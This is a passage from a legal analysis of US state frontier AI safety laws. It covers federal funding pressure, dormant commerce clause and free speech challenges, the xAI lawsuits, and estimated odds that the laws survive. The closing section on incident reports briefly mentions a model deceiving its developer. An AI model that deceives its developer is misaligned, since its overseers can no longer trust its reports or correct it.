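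Condition 50 shows how a state that won in court could lose much of the benefit by signing a grant agreement. California's net neutrality law has not been repealed, but providers can now cite the contract if the state enforces it. Condition 50 does not cover AI laws, and an AI condition would be much less closely connected to broadband. But an agency could write a similar promise about SB 53 into another grant, and California would have to decide whether to accept the money on those terms.

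### Pressure without a ruling

Louisiana legislators withdrew AI bills before NTIA had defined what makes a state law "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026) reported on 1 April that members of both parties had done so after hearing that administration officials opposed the bills and had threatened the state's broadband funding.

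State Senator Jay Luneau, a Democrat, abandoned a bill on how insurance companies use AI. "We stand to lose a lot of money in the state of Louisiana," he said. Representative Vincent Cox, a Republican, withdrew two bills after Governor Jeff Landry, also a Republican, told him of the administration's opposition. One would have restricted commercial use of AI imitations of a person's voice or likeness, and the other would have required employers to disclose their use of AI automation. Cox said he liked his bills but added that "our rural parishes need broadband".

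The sponsors gave the funding threat as their reason for withdrawing the bills, which is unusually direct evidence that it worked. The bills might have failed anyway, and legislators may find it convenient to blame Washington, but Cox and Luneau had little to gain from inventing an excuse to abandon their own proposals. Even if they expected the administration to lose in court, a lawsuit could hold up the money for years, which was reason enough to withdraw a bill.

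None of the three bills concerned catastrophic risk, so Louisiana's experience is better evidence about the order's reach than about frontier safety. Utah's HB 286 is the closer case, though the White House memo against it did not mention broadband money. The two episodes suggest that federal pressure works best on bills in states where Republican leaders want to avoid a fight with the president.

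Pressure has had less effect on states that already had frontier laws or were close to passing them. New York completed its amendment to RAISE in March 2026 and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July, even though both states' broadband money was at risk. Bullock had expected this difference because large Democratic states can better afford to lose the funds and their politicians gain from opposing Trump. But even a rich state may yield when the sum is large and the bill is not a priority. In June 2025 a California legislator withdrew a bill requiring $15 broadband plans, saying that it put $1.86 billion at risk.

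Under this pattern, safety duties already in force fare better than efforts to extend them to new states. Losing a bill like Utah's matters little as long as California's SB 53 survives, because it already covers the same developers. The loss would matter more if Congress or a court removed the existing laws, because fewer states would have replacements ready.

### What would settle the question

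A formal denial of funds would give the courts a specific decision to review. If Commerce published a list that included SB 53 and NTIA then denied California funds on that basis, the state could sue in federal court in Washington, D.C. An appeal would go to the D.C. Circuit, which decided *Mozilla*. A ruling that NTIA lacked authority would remove most of the threat to BEAD money, but other grants are governed by different statutes and might need separate cases. A higher court's decision on the Transportation Department's immigration conditions could settle some of the same questions sooner.

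Courts would test the FCC's power to displace state law only after the agency adopted a standard and a state or company challenged it. Testing the FTC's theory would require a case in which a company shows that a particular state duty would force it to mislead its customers.

Congress could settle the matter faster than any court. It could authorize NTIA to consider state AI laws, which would fix the main defect in the BEAD plan, or forbid NTIA to consider them, which would end the plan. Republicans tried to pass an authorization during the 2025 fight over the moratorium. Their final drafts would have put BEAD money at risk only for states that accepted part of a new $500 million fund. The Congress that takes office in January 2027 is more likely to try to forbid the plan, but Trump could veto a separate bill, so Democrats would probably have to attach the prohibition to a spending bill that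 he needed to sign.

The administration has little reason to decide quickly. As long as NTIA has not named any states or refused any money, states have no final decision to challenge, and legislators who need the money must still account for the risk of losing it.

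## Whether the dormant commerce clause forbids state frontier rules

The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force can challenge state AI laws under the dormant commerce clause without relying on a federal statute or regulation, and so can any company that a state law burdens. If the clause forbade SB 53, a court could block the law without the preemption statute that the White House has failed to get from Congress. The clause very probably does not forbid SB 53, because the law treats local and out-of-state developers alike and costs them little. A state law that stopped a developer from releasing a model anywhere in the country would be far more vulnerable.

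Arnold & Porter's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025) divides the doctrine into three principles on discrimination, regulation beyond the state's borders, and excessive burdens. Courts usually consider them in that order.

### Laws that favor local businesses

A state may not protect its own businesses by burdening competitors from other states. New York once barred milk from out-of-state farms unless buyers had paid those farmers the minimum price that New York guaranteed its own. This kept Vermont farmers from using their lower costs to undercut New York farmers, and the Supreme Court blocked the rule in *Baldwin v. Seelig* (1935). Courts uphold a discriminatory law only if the state shows that it serves a legitimate purpose that no neutral rule would serve, and states rarely succeed.

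A law does not discriminate merely because the companies it burdens are based elsewhere. Maryland once barred oil producers from running gas stations. The state had no producers of its own, so only outside companies had to give up their stations. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), partly because out-of-state chains that did not produce oil could still compete in Maryland. The precedent helps New York and Illinois, whose frontier laws apply mainly to companies based in California.

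### Conduct outside the state

Connecticut required beer suppliers from other states to affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighboring states. A brewer could hardly offer a discount in Massachusetts without also lowering its Connecticut price. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement in *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989) and rejected laws whose practical effect is to control commerce "occurring wholly outside the boundaries" of the state.

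Challengers later read that sentence as a nearly automatic ban on state laws that change how companies behave elsewhere. That reading would put every frontier safety law at risk of being struck down, since a developer cannot follow a safety framework in California alone.

### Pike balancing

A neutral law that stays within the state's borders can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). A company grew cantaloupes in Arizona and packed them at its plant about 30 miles away in California. An Arizona official ordered it to pack them in Arizona, so that buyers would know the high-quality fruit came from there. The Court struck down the order, which would have required the company to build a second plant for about $200,000.

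The challenger must first show a substantial burden on interstate commerce before a court will weigh that burden against the law's benefits. The court may also ask whether the state could have achieved as much with a less burdensome rule. Bullock points out that the justices in *Pike* expressly distinguished Arizona's order from safety legislation, a field in which they had long accepted local rules.

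A state safety law can still violate the dormant commerce clause. Illinois once required trucks to have curved mudguards, while Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck driving between the two states had to change its mudguards on the way. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Court held that the Illinois law placed an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. AI companies could model a lawsuit on *Bibb* if one state ever required what another forbade.

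### How the justices divided over pork

The leading modern case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), concerned California's Proposition 12. The measure, which about 63 percent of voters approved in 2018, bans the sale in the state of pork from the offspring of sows kept in stalls too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost would fall first on farmers in states such as Iowa and North Carolina.

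Two farm groups sued, alleging that compliance would raise production costs by 9.2 percent at the farm and require $290 million to $348 million in new capital, according to the opinions, which FindLaw reproduces. Packers cut up each pig and sell the parts in many states, so farmers would have to change how they raised pigs whose meat was mostly sold outside California. The groups conceded that the law treated Californian and outside farmers alike. The lower courts dismissed the case before trial, and in May 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by 5 to 4, although the federal government had argued for the farmers.

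All nine justices rejected the nearly automatic ban. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion, read *Baldwin*, *Healy* and a similar liquor case as decisions against protectionism. He warned that a general rule against controlling conduct elsewhere would threaten many ordinary state laws, since income taxes, environmental rules, libel law and securities law all affect how people act in other states. He left some territorial limits in place and noted that courts must still sometimes decide where one state's authority ends and another's begins.

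The justices then split over *Pike*, and no single opinion on it won a majority.

| Question in *Ross* | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the clause almost automatically forbid neutral laws that control conduct in other states? | 0 | 9 |
| Can courts weigh a burden on commerce against noneconomic benefits such as animal welfare? | 6: Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson | 3: Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
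| Did the farm groups adequately allege a substantial burden? | 5: Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Barrett, Jackson | 4: Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch |
| Should their lawsuit continue? | 4: Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | 5: Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett |

The farm groups thus lost even though a majority of the justices agreed with them on each part of the *Pike* test. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the burden was substantial but that a court could not compare it with the benefits. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan accepted that courts could make such comparisons, but they did not think the burden was substantial.

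The justices' disagreement about the burden matters most for AI. Gorsuch and the three justices who joined him on this point thought that farmers could give all their pigs more room, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. In their view, if some farmers lost customers to others who complied, that changed who sold pork without harming the interstate market. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that the market was so interconnected that even farmers who did not want to sell in California would have to comply. He relied on *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which the Court had counted the nationwide reach of an Illinois takeover law as a burden under *Pike*.

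The *Pike* test therefore survives, but Legal Planet's *Has the Supreme Court Declared Open Season on Interstate Commerce* (2023) calls its application to neutral laws unclear. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented, wrote that six justices had kept *Pike* balancing but that the four-justice opinion on the burden controlled. A lower court that follows him will require specific facts showing harm to the interstate market, beyond higher costs for some companies, before it weighs the burden against the law's benefits. If the justices who decided *Ross* kept to their views, a challenger with stronger evidence of a burden could win over Sotomayor or Kagan, and either vote would make a majority.

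### Appeals court rulings since the pork case

Drug companies have had the most success in preserving the territorial argument. Minnesota barred generic drug makers from imposing an "excessive price increase" on drugs that reached consumers in the state. Manufacturers mostly sell to national wholesalers, which resell to pharmacies. In *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and neighboring states, kept the law on hold. According to Manatt's *Appeals Court Enjoins Minnesota Generics Pricing Law*, the judges found that Minnesota was controlling the price of sales between two companies outside the state. The O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* counts this among the first major appeals rulings on the subject after *Ross*.

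Other courts have been less receptive to these challenges. An appeals court struck down a similar Maryland law in 2018, but a federal judge in Illinois refused in 2025 to block Illinois's version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices*. The trade group appealed to the Seventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) urged that court to reverse. A Colorado judge rejected a challenge to a drug discount law because the industry had not shown that the law controlled business outside the state, as Law360's *Colo. Exits Pharma Group's Challenge Of Drug Discount Law* reports. Drugmakers have asked the Eighth Circuit to extend its Minnesota ruling to a Missouri discount law, according to Courthouse News.

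The closest drug case for SB 53 is in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and concerns a California law against deals in which a drugmaker pays a competitor to delay a generic. A district judge held in 2025 that California could not apply the law to settlements when none of the parties, the agreement or the sales had any connection with the state (MLex's *California pay-for-delay law improperly extends beyond state, US judge rules* (2025)). California argued on appeal that the dormant commerce clause contains no separate rule against reaching outside the state, and that other parts of the Constitution already limit such laws (MLex's *California AG asks US appeals court to reverse judgment* (2025)). The Ninth Circuit heard argument on 19 May 2026 (Atkins's *Calif. Urges 9th Circ. To Revive Pay-For-Delay Restrictions* (2026)) and apparently had not ruled by early December.

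States once seemed likely to lose most often in cases about online services. In 2003 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that Vermont could not punish people for putting sexual material harmful to minors on the internet, because a publisher could not block it only in Vermont. The judges expected courts to treat the internet as a subject that needs a single national rule. That decision is weaker now because websites can locate most of their users and because *Ross* rejected the broad reading of *Healy*. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* notes that the justices were unanimous on the latter point.

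Recent disputes about online laws have mainly concerned free speech. When the trade group NetChoice challenged California's design rules for services that children use, it also raised a commerce clause claim, but the Ninth Circuit's March 2026 decision did not rest on that claim, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). The clause has therefore done little to limit state online laws since *Ross*, though appeals courts have said little about how it applies to them.

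California's climate disclosure laws offer a closer comparison with SB 53. One requires companies doing business in California with revenues of at least $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks, wherever those risks arise. Business groups argued that it regulated conduct outside the state. The district court dismissed their commerce clause claims but let their free speech claim go forward, according to Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Stays Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261*. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reported that in November 2026 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked the financial-risk reporting requirement but let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. A company challenging SB 53's publication duties would probably do better under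 the First Amendment than under the commerce clause.

### SB 53 under each test

SB 53 does not favor local firms. Its thresholds for computing power and revenue apply wherever a company is based, and some of the largest companies it covers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have their headquarters in California. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* concludes that none of the significant state AI laws it examines discriminates against outsiders. California is in a better position than it was with its pork law. Californians eat pork but raise few pigs, so voters could put the cost of that law on farmers who had no vote in the state. When legislators passed SB 53, they had to answer to a powerful local industry.

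It is harder to say whether SB 53 governs conduct outside the state. Suppose a company trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in California. Its safety framework must cover even models it uses only internally, so the law reaches decisions its engineers make in Texas. But SB 53 does not tell them how to train the model, and unlike the Connecticut and Minnesota laws, it sets no price or other term for sales in another state. California can argue that it only requires a company doing business there to describe its safety practices truthfully and keep its commitments. In an article about Illinois's act, Akerman compares this approach to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose risks and lets the public judge them.

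The weakness in SB 53's wording is that its definition of a frontier developer, unlike the scope of New York's amended act, doesn't require any connection with the state. Read literally, the definition covers a company that trains a model in Texas, keeps its staff there and blocks Californian customers. That company could not escape the law by leaving the California market, the option Gorsuch stressed in *Ross*, and its situation would fit Roberts's concern about producers who must obey a state where they don't sell. The company could also rely on the Due Process and Full Faith and Credit Clauses, which, as an article in Reason explains, forbid a state from regulating out-of-state conduct with which it has no significant contact.

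This weakness would probably not invalidate the whole law. A court could read the definition as covering only developers with some tie to California, or block enforcement only against a company without one. The major developers all have customers in the state.

A challenger would also have trouble proving a heavy burden under *Pike*. Even by an industry estimate, a comparable federal reporting rule would cost a company at SB 53's threshold only about 0.16 percent of its revenue. The pork producers alleged that production costs would rise 9.2 percent and that farms across the country would have to be rebuilt, and four justices still found no substantial burden. One figure is a share of revenue and the other is an increase in production costs, but the gap between them is very wide. SB 53 also adds little to what the major developers already did voluntarily.

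The challenger could try to count the burden beyond one state, since the Court in *Healy* asked what would happen if many states passed similar laws. If twenty states copied SB 53, a developer could publish the same framework in all of them and would mainly have more incident reports to file. The burden would be greater if the states wrote conflicting definitions or demanded different audits, and the case would then begin to look like *Bibb*.

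California can argue that its law benefits residents who would otherwise die or lose property in a catastrophe. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that frontier laws are unlikely to deliver the safety they promise. This objection has some force, because nobody has yet shown that SB 53 reduced any risk. But the *Pike* test refers to "putative" benefits, and Bullock thinks it unlikely that a federal court would replace a legislature's judgment on safety with its own. A legislature can reasonably think that a company is more careful when it must publish its plan and faces penalties for ignoring it. Because the burden is so small, the state does not need to prove a large benefit.

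### Whether software differs from pork

Critics of state AI laws argue that *Ross* should not decide the matter. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI systems are tied to interstate commerce much more closely than a farm product is, because one model serves every state. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* makes a related case, conceding that *Ross* narrowed the doctrine but insisting that the doctrine is "far from dormant".

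The argument is accurate about training, but a similar one has already failed. Kavanaugh wrote that farmers would find it "practically all but impossible" to sort pigs by the state where the meat would be sold, and that California's 13 percent share of the market was too large to give up. In this respect, the pork market already worked like a single product serving every state. Only four justices would have let the case continue on those facts.

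Software is in some ways easier to adapt than pork. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that modern platforms can tailor their services to each jurisdiction's law, and that the president's executive order relies on an outdated assumption that they cannot. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI changed its Grok chatbot in Minnesota after the state banned tools that make fake nude images. That example concerns outputs, however. A company can filter outputs by location or block a state entirely, but it cannot train one model to different safety standards for California and Nevada. The essay's point is therefore a strong defense of state rules about outputs and a weaker defense of rules about development. It still helps defend SB 53, because a company that can block Californian users can choose to leave the California market.

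Challengers could also compare AI to a highway. Several of the cases that struck down neutral laws, including *Bibb*, concerned interstate transport such as trucks and trains, and even Sotomayor treated burdens on "an artery of commerce" as close to the core of the *Pike* test. As more businesses come to depend on a few frontier models, a state rule that interrupted those models could affect trade in every state. SB 53 does not interrupt them, so the comparison would matter only for a much stricter law.

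The democratic objection deserves more weight than the technical one. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation warns that states may extend their power in ways that Congress has little capacity to notice and correct. Kavanaugh made a similar complaint about California imposing its preferences on the rest of the country, and suggested that challengers try the Import-Export, Privileges and Immunities, and Full Faith and Credit Clauses. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* applies this reasoning to AI and argues that it has received too little attention.

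Gorsuch replied that a rule against influential states would leave voters in large states with less power over their own markets than voters in small ones. He added that companies wanting a national rule could ask Congress for one, and noted that the pork industry had asked repeatedly and failed. AI companies are in much the same position after the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025. Congress has noticed state AI laws, so the worry about its capacity is weaker here than for an obscure regulation.

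### A state ban on releasing a model

A state could go further and prohibit the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The RAISE Act contained a similar rule on deployment before New York amended it. A court's ruling would depend on where the ban applied.

A ban on offering the model to people in California would probably survive a dormant commerce clause challenge. It would resemble Proposition 12. States have long kept products out of their own markets, and Gorsuch gave horsemeat, fireworks and plastic bags as examples. The ban would treat all developers alike, and a developer could block Californian users and keep operating elsewhere. The burden on interstate commerce would be heavier than SB 53's, particularly if businesses in other states depended on Californian customers having the same model, but the state's safety interest would also be stronger if it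 could show that the model was dangerous.

A ban on releasing the model anywhere would be much harder to defend. A Texan developer's sale to a customer in Florida does not involve California, and forbidding it would come close to what *Healy* condemned, even on the narrower reading that survives. In *Edgar*, a majority of the Court relied on *Pike* to strike down an Illinois law that let a state official hold up a nationwide offer for a company's shares, including offers to shareholders in other states. Roberts relied on *Edgar* in his *Ross* dissent, and Gorsuch's opinion did not overrule it. Frazier (2026) would go further than current law. In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, he gives a name to a principle against state laws that foreclose access, which he finds in more than a century of Supreme Court decisions. His theory would apply most plainly to a law like a nationwide release ban, whereas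 SB 53 does not foreclose access.

California would have a better argument against a developer located in San Francisco, because a state has power over what people do within its territory, including publishing a model from an office there. But the Ninth Circuit held in *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies* (2015) that California could not require a royalty on art sold in other states, even when the seller lived in California. A developer would argue that each release to a customer elsewhere is also an out-of-state transaction. *Ross* may have weakened *Sam Francis*, and the pay-for-delay case could show how much of that precedent still applies.

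A state has a more sympathetic case for a ban that reaches beyond its borders when anyone can download a model's weights. If a developer posts the weights in Nevada, Californians can obtain copies within minutes, and so can anyone who wants to attack California from abroad. A ban limited to California would do very little. This would give a court a reason to value the wider ban more highly under *Pike*, but the objection would remain that one state was deciding what people in the other forty-nine could use.

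### The odds, and the ruling that would settle them

Bullock expects the frontier safety laws to survive dormant commerce clause challenges, and later cases give little reason to disagree. The estimates below are rough judgments based on the precedents above. They assume that someone sues on commerce clause grounds alone and that the case reaches an appeals court.

| Law | Chance that its main duties survive | Main weakness |
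|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 95 percent | No stated connection between the developer and California |
| New York RAISE Act | 95 percent | The Second Circuit's older internet ruling |
| Illinois SB 315 | 90 percent | Audits of companies based in other states |
| Ban on releasing a model within the state | 80 percent | Heavier burden on customers and businesses elsewhere |
| Nationwide ban, applied to a developer in the state | 40 percent | Controls sales to customers in other states |
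| Nationwide ban, applied to a developer outside the state | 10 percent | Controls dealings that have no connection with the state |

Illinois's chance is a little lower because the Seventh Circuit, in *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), struck down Indiana rules on how out-of-state makers of vaping liquid had to design and secure their factories. Requiring an audit of a Californian developer's safety practices also regulates the internal operations of an out-of-state company. But Indiana prescribed the details of production, while SB 315 has an auditor check whether the developer complies with the act and the developer's own plan. *Ross* has also made *Legato Vapors* less secure as precedent.

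The Ninth Circuit's pending decision in the pay-for-delay case, *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Bonta*, matters because it will bind the judges who would hear a challenge to SB 53. If the court agrees with California that no separate territorial rule exists, its reasoning will be hard to reconcile with the Eighth Circuit's in the Minnesota case, giving the Supreme Court a good reason to take up the question. A Supreme Court ruling that *Healy* now covers only price controls and protectionism would make SB 53 nearly safe from this kind of challenge and improve the prospects of a release ban. A ruling that states may not regulate any commercial conduct outside their borders would almost certainly end a nationwide ban and could invite challenges to the duties on internal use of models.

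Neither ruling would settle *Pike* unless five justices agreed on whether a law imposes a substantial burden when companies must change a single national product to comply with it. If they said yes, SB 53's low cost would still count in its favor, but states would find it much riskier to prescribe how developers train their models.

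## What lawsuits against state AI laws have decided so far

No court has ruled on SB 53, RAISE or SB 315, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have sued over any of them. The closest AI cases are three suits that xAI brought against other state laws. In two of them, judges refused to grant xAI a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a law while a case proceeds. In the third, Colorado replaced its law before any judge had considered an injunction. A November 2026 ruling on California's climate disclosure laws may matter more to the frontier acts than all three xAI suits.

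| | California AB 2013 | Colorado SB 24-205 | Minnesota HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Public summaries of training data | Discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring | "Nudification" tools, which make fake nude images |
| xAI sued | 29 December 2025 | 9 April 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Claims | Free speech, taking of trade secrets, vagueness | Free speech, commerce clause, vagueness, equal protection | Free speech |
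| Justice Department's role | No known filing | Moved to join as a plaintiff, on equal protection grounds | Statement of interest, with no position on the injunction |
| Ruling | Injunction denied, 4 March 2026 | None; enforcement suspended by agreement | Injunction denied, 4 September 2026 |
| Position by early December 2026 | Appeal apparently pending in the Ninth Circuit | Law replaced in May; case apparently on hold | Appeal apparently pending in the Eighth Circuit |

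### How Colorado's law changed without a ruling

Colorado's 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care that their AI systems did not discriminate in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and education. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the law on 24 April (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). It made two equal protection arguments. It said that a developer liable for unequal results would have to adjust its model's outputs by race or sex, and that an exemption for systems meant to increase diversity allowed deliberate discrimination. The department did not mention interstate commerce in its complaint, although the president had set up a task force partly to bring claims on that ground. Neither equal protection argument could apply to the frontier acts, because they do not regulate how models treat different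 groups of people.

Three days later a magistrate judge approved an agreement between the parties. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the state's attorney general from even opening an investigation into violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after the state finishes writing its rules. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, so the parties had suspended that law's enforcement before the legislature wrote it. The attorney general could not later punish violations from the covered period.

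The legislature replaced the law in May. xAI's suit was only part of the reason. Governor Jared Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser had both criticized the original law, and legislators had already postponed it to 30 June without agreeing on amendments. But the suit gave officials who disliked the law a reason to stop defending it, and the federal government's support for the suit made it harder to keep the law as it was.

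A state can therefore weaken a law under legal pressure even if the challenger might have lost. California looks much less likely to weaken SB 53 this way. It defended AB 2013 against xAI's challenge, and after the March ruling its justice department said it "celebrates this key win", according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). California's position could change with its officeholders, and Newsom, who signed SB 53, leaves the governorship in January 2027.

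### Training data in California

AB 2013 is the closest of the three laws to the frontier acts, because it requires AI developers to publish information about their products. They must post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material.

xAI called this a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its complaint, Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. It argued that the state was taking its property without compensation, forcing it to speak and leaving it to guess what the law required. Judge Jesus Bernal found that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed on any of these claims. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not declare the law constitutional.

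The property claim would be weaker against SB 53. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. AB 2013 has no such provision, and it covers models released since January 2022, including some released before their developers could have known about the disclosure requirement. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic have posted the summaries AB 2013 requires without suing, which makes it harder for xAI to show that compliance means giving up anything valuable.

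On appeal, xAI called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California answered that facts that help people choose between AI models are "classic commercial speech" (MLex, 2026, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed a brief supporting the state with 28 scholars and civil society groups. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization, also supports California. Its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* urges the court to give governments substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

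### Delay in Minnesota

Minnesota's law makes the owner of a website, app or program liable for up to $500,000 per violation if users can make fake nude images of real people with it, even if the owner did not intend that use. xAI argued that the law was too broad and restricted speech because of its content. The Justice Department's filing argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry, but it did not address whether the judge should block the law (Constantin, 2026, *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*).

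Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI an injunction against Minnesota's ban on image "nudification" without deciding the free speech question. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he refused mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law and had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that he found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state.

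The ruling barely addresses whether a state may compel disclosure, but its reasoning about delay could affect challenges to the frontier acts. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and Illinois enacted SB 315 five months ago. A developer that now asked for an emergency order against either would have to explain why it had waited. It could still challenge the law in an ordinary lawsuit, but the law would be in force in the meantime.

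### Why free speech is the greater threat

The frontier acts would probably survive a commerce clause challenge because they place so little burden on companies. That would not protect them from a free speech claim, because a state that forces a company to say something must justify doing so even when the statement takes little work to write.

California's climate disclosure laws survived a commerce clause claim in the district court, but the Ninth Circuit later blocked one of them entirely and part of the other on free speech grounds.

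How much a state must prove depends on the kind of speech it compels. The easiest test for a state to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio required lawyers who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost to add that those clients might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement because it compelled only factual, uncontroversial information about the service and was reasonably related to preventing deception. The Ninth Circuit has extended this test to safety disclosures, and in 2019 it let Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers about federal guidelines on radiation exposure.

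Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech that falls outside *Zauderer*. The state needs a substantial interest, and the disclosure must directly advance that interest without going much further than necessary. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to noncommercial speech. States usually lose under that test, which requires them to have a compelling interest and no less restrictive way of serving it.

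xAI wants the Ninth Circuit to confine *Zauderer* to misleading advertisements, or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj warns that this would call into question SB 53, RAISE and many ordinary disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes opponents of the suit who considered a broad win for xAI unlikely but very damaging. They were speaking in July, before the climate ruling.

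### Facts and opinions in the Ninth Circuit

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the social media company X challenged a California law that required large platforms to report on their content moderation twice a year. Each platform had to tell the attorney general whether and how it defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories, and what it did about them, and the state would publish the reports. The Ninth Circuit held that requiring these disclosures probably violated the First Amendment. The judges reasoned that a platform takes a position on a political controversy when it explains what it counts as hate speech, so they treated the reports as noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny.

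The climate case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, distinguished between disclosures in a similar way on 9 November 2026. A split panel allowed mandatory reporting of emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy, reasoning that these reports "function like product warnings in capital markets", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The majority applied intermediate scrutiny and did not decide whether the *Zauderer* test, which is easier for a law to pass, might apply.

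The judges rejected a duty to report the emissions of suppliers and customers, because those emissions depended on other people's conduct. They also rejected the climate-risk reports that the second law, SB 261, required. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that those reports required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, and to judge how climate change should influence business strategy. The majority considered such judgments subjective and politically contested, and applied strict scrutiny.

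The decision was preliminary, and WilmerHale expected further review. If the decision stands, it will be a more dangerous precedent for SB 53 than anything in the xAI cases.

### A published safety framework

A safety framework contains both factual statements and judgments. A developer that describes who can access its model weights or which tests it runs is reporting facts about its own operations, much as a company does when it discloses its factories' emissions. But the developer is making a judgment about events that may never happen when it explains what would make a model too dangerous, or summarizes its assessment of catastrophic risk in a transparency report.

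A challenger would stress how much this looks like SB 261. That law required large companies to post a report evaluating their climate risks and the steps they would take to mitigate them, according to Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk Reporting Requirements* (2025). One could describe a safety framework in nearly the same words. Some catastrophic risks also depend on what users do with a model, which the challenger could compare to the emissions of a company's suppliers and customers.

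California has good answers. A framework describes what a company does to make its own product safe, which is clearly useful to a customer deciding whether to rely on the model. SB 53 does not require developers to predict legislation or say how society should treat AI. It also regulates conduct, since developers must follow their frameworks as well as publish them. And the risk that someone will use a model to build a biological weapon is less partisan than climate policy or hate speech, though experts disagree about how large it is.

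The choice of test would probably decide the case. Under intermediate scrutiny California should win, although it would need better evidence than it has now. In *Sanchez* the judges relied on studies showing that companies cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent when they had to report them. No comparable study shows that safety frameworks make catastrophes less likely. California could instead rely on its interest in informing customers and investors, which does not require proof that the frameworks reduce risk.

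Under strict scrutiny, the state would have a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths but would struggle to show that it had no less restrictive option. The *Sanchez* judges thought California could have encouraged voluntary climate reports or regulated emissions directly. Similar alternatives exist for AI, since developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 and a state could set safety standards itself. California can reply that companies had disclosed inconsistently and could stop at any time. Its legislators chose disclosure as a lighter burden than binding standards. It would be perverse to count that choice against them, but the reasoning in *Sanchez* would allow a court to do so.

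As a rough estimate, the duty to publish a framework has about a 65 percent chance of surviving a free speech challenge in the Ninth Circuit, compared with a 95 percent chance that SB 53's main duties would survive a commerce clause challenge. The required summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments have a lower chance of surviving a free speech challenge, perhaps 55 percent, because they consist almost entirely of predictions.

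### A confidential incident report

Incident reports are much safer, at about 90 percent. Most would describe past events in a developer's own business, such as a theft of model weights that led to injuries. A report that a model deceived its developer requires more judgment, because the company must decide whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

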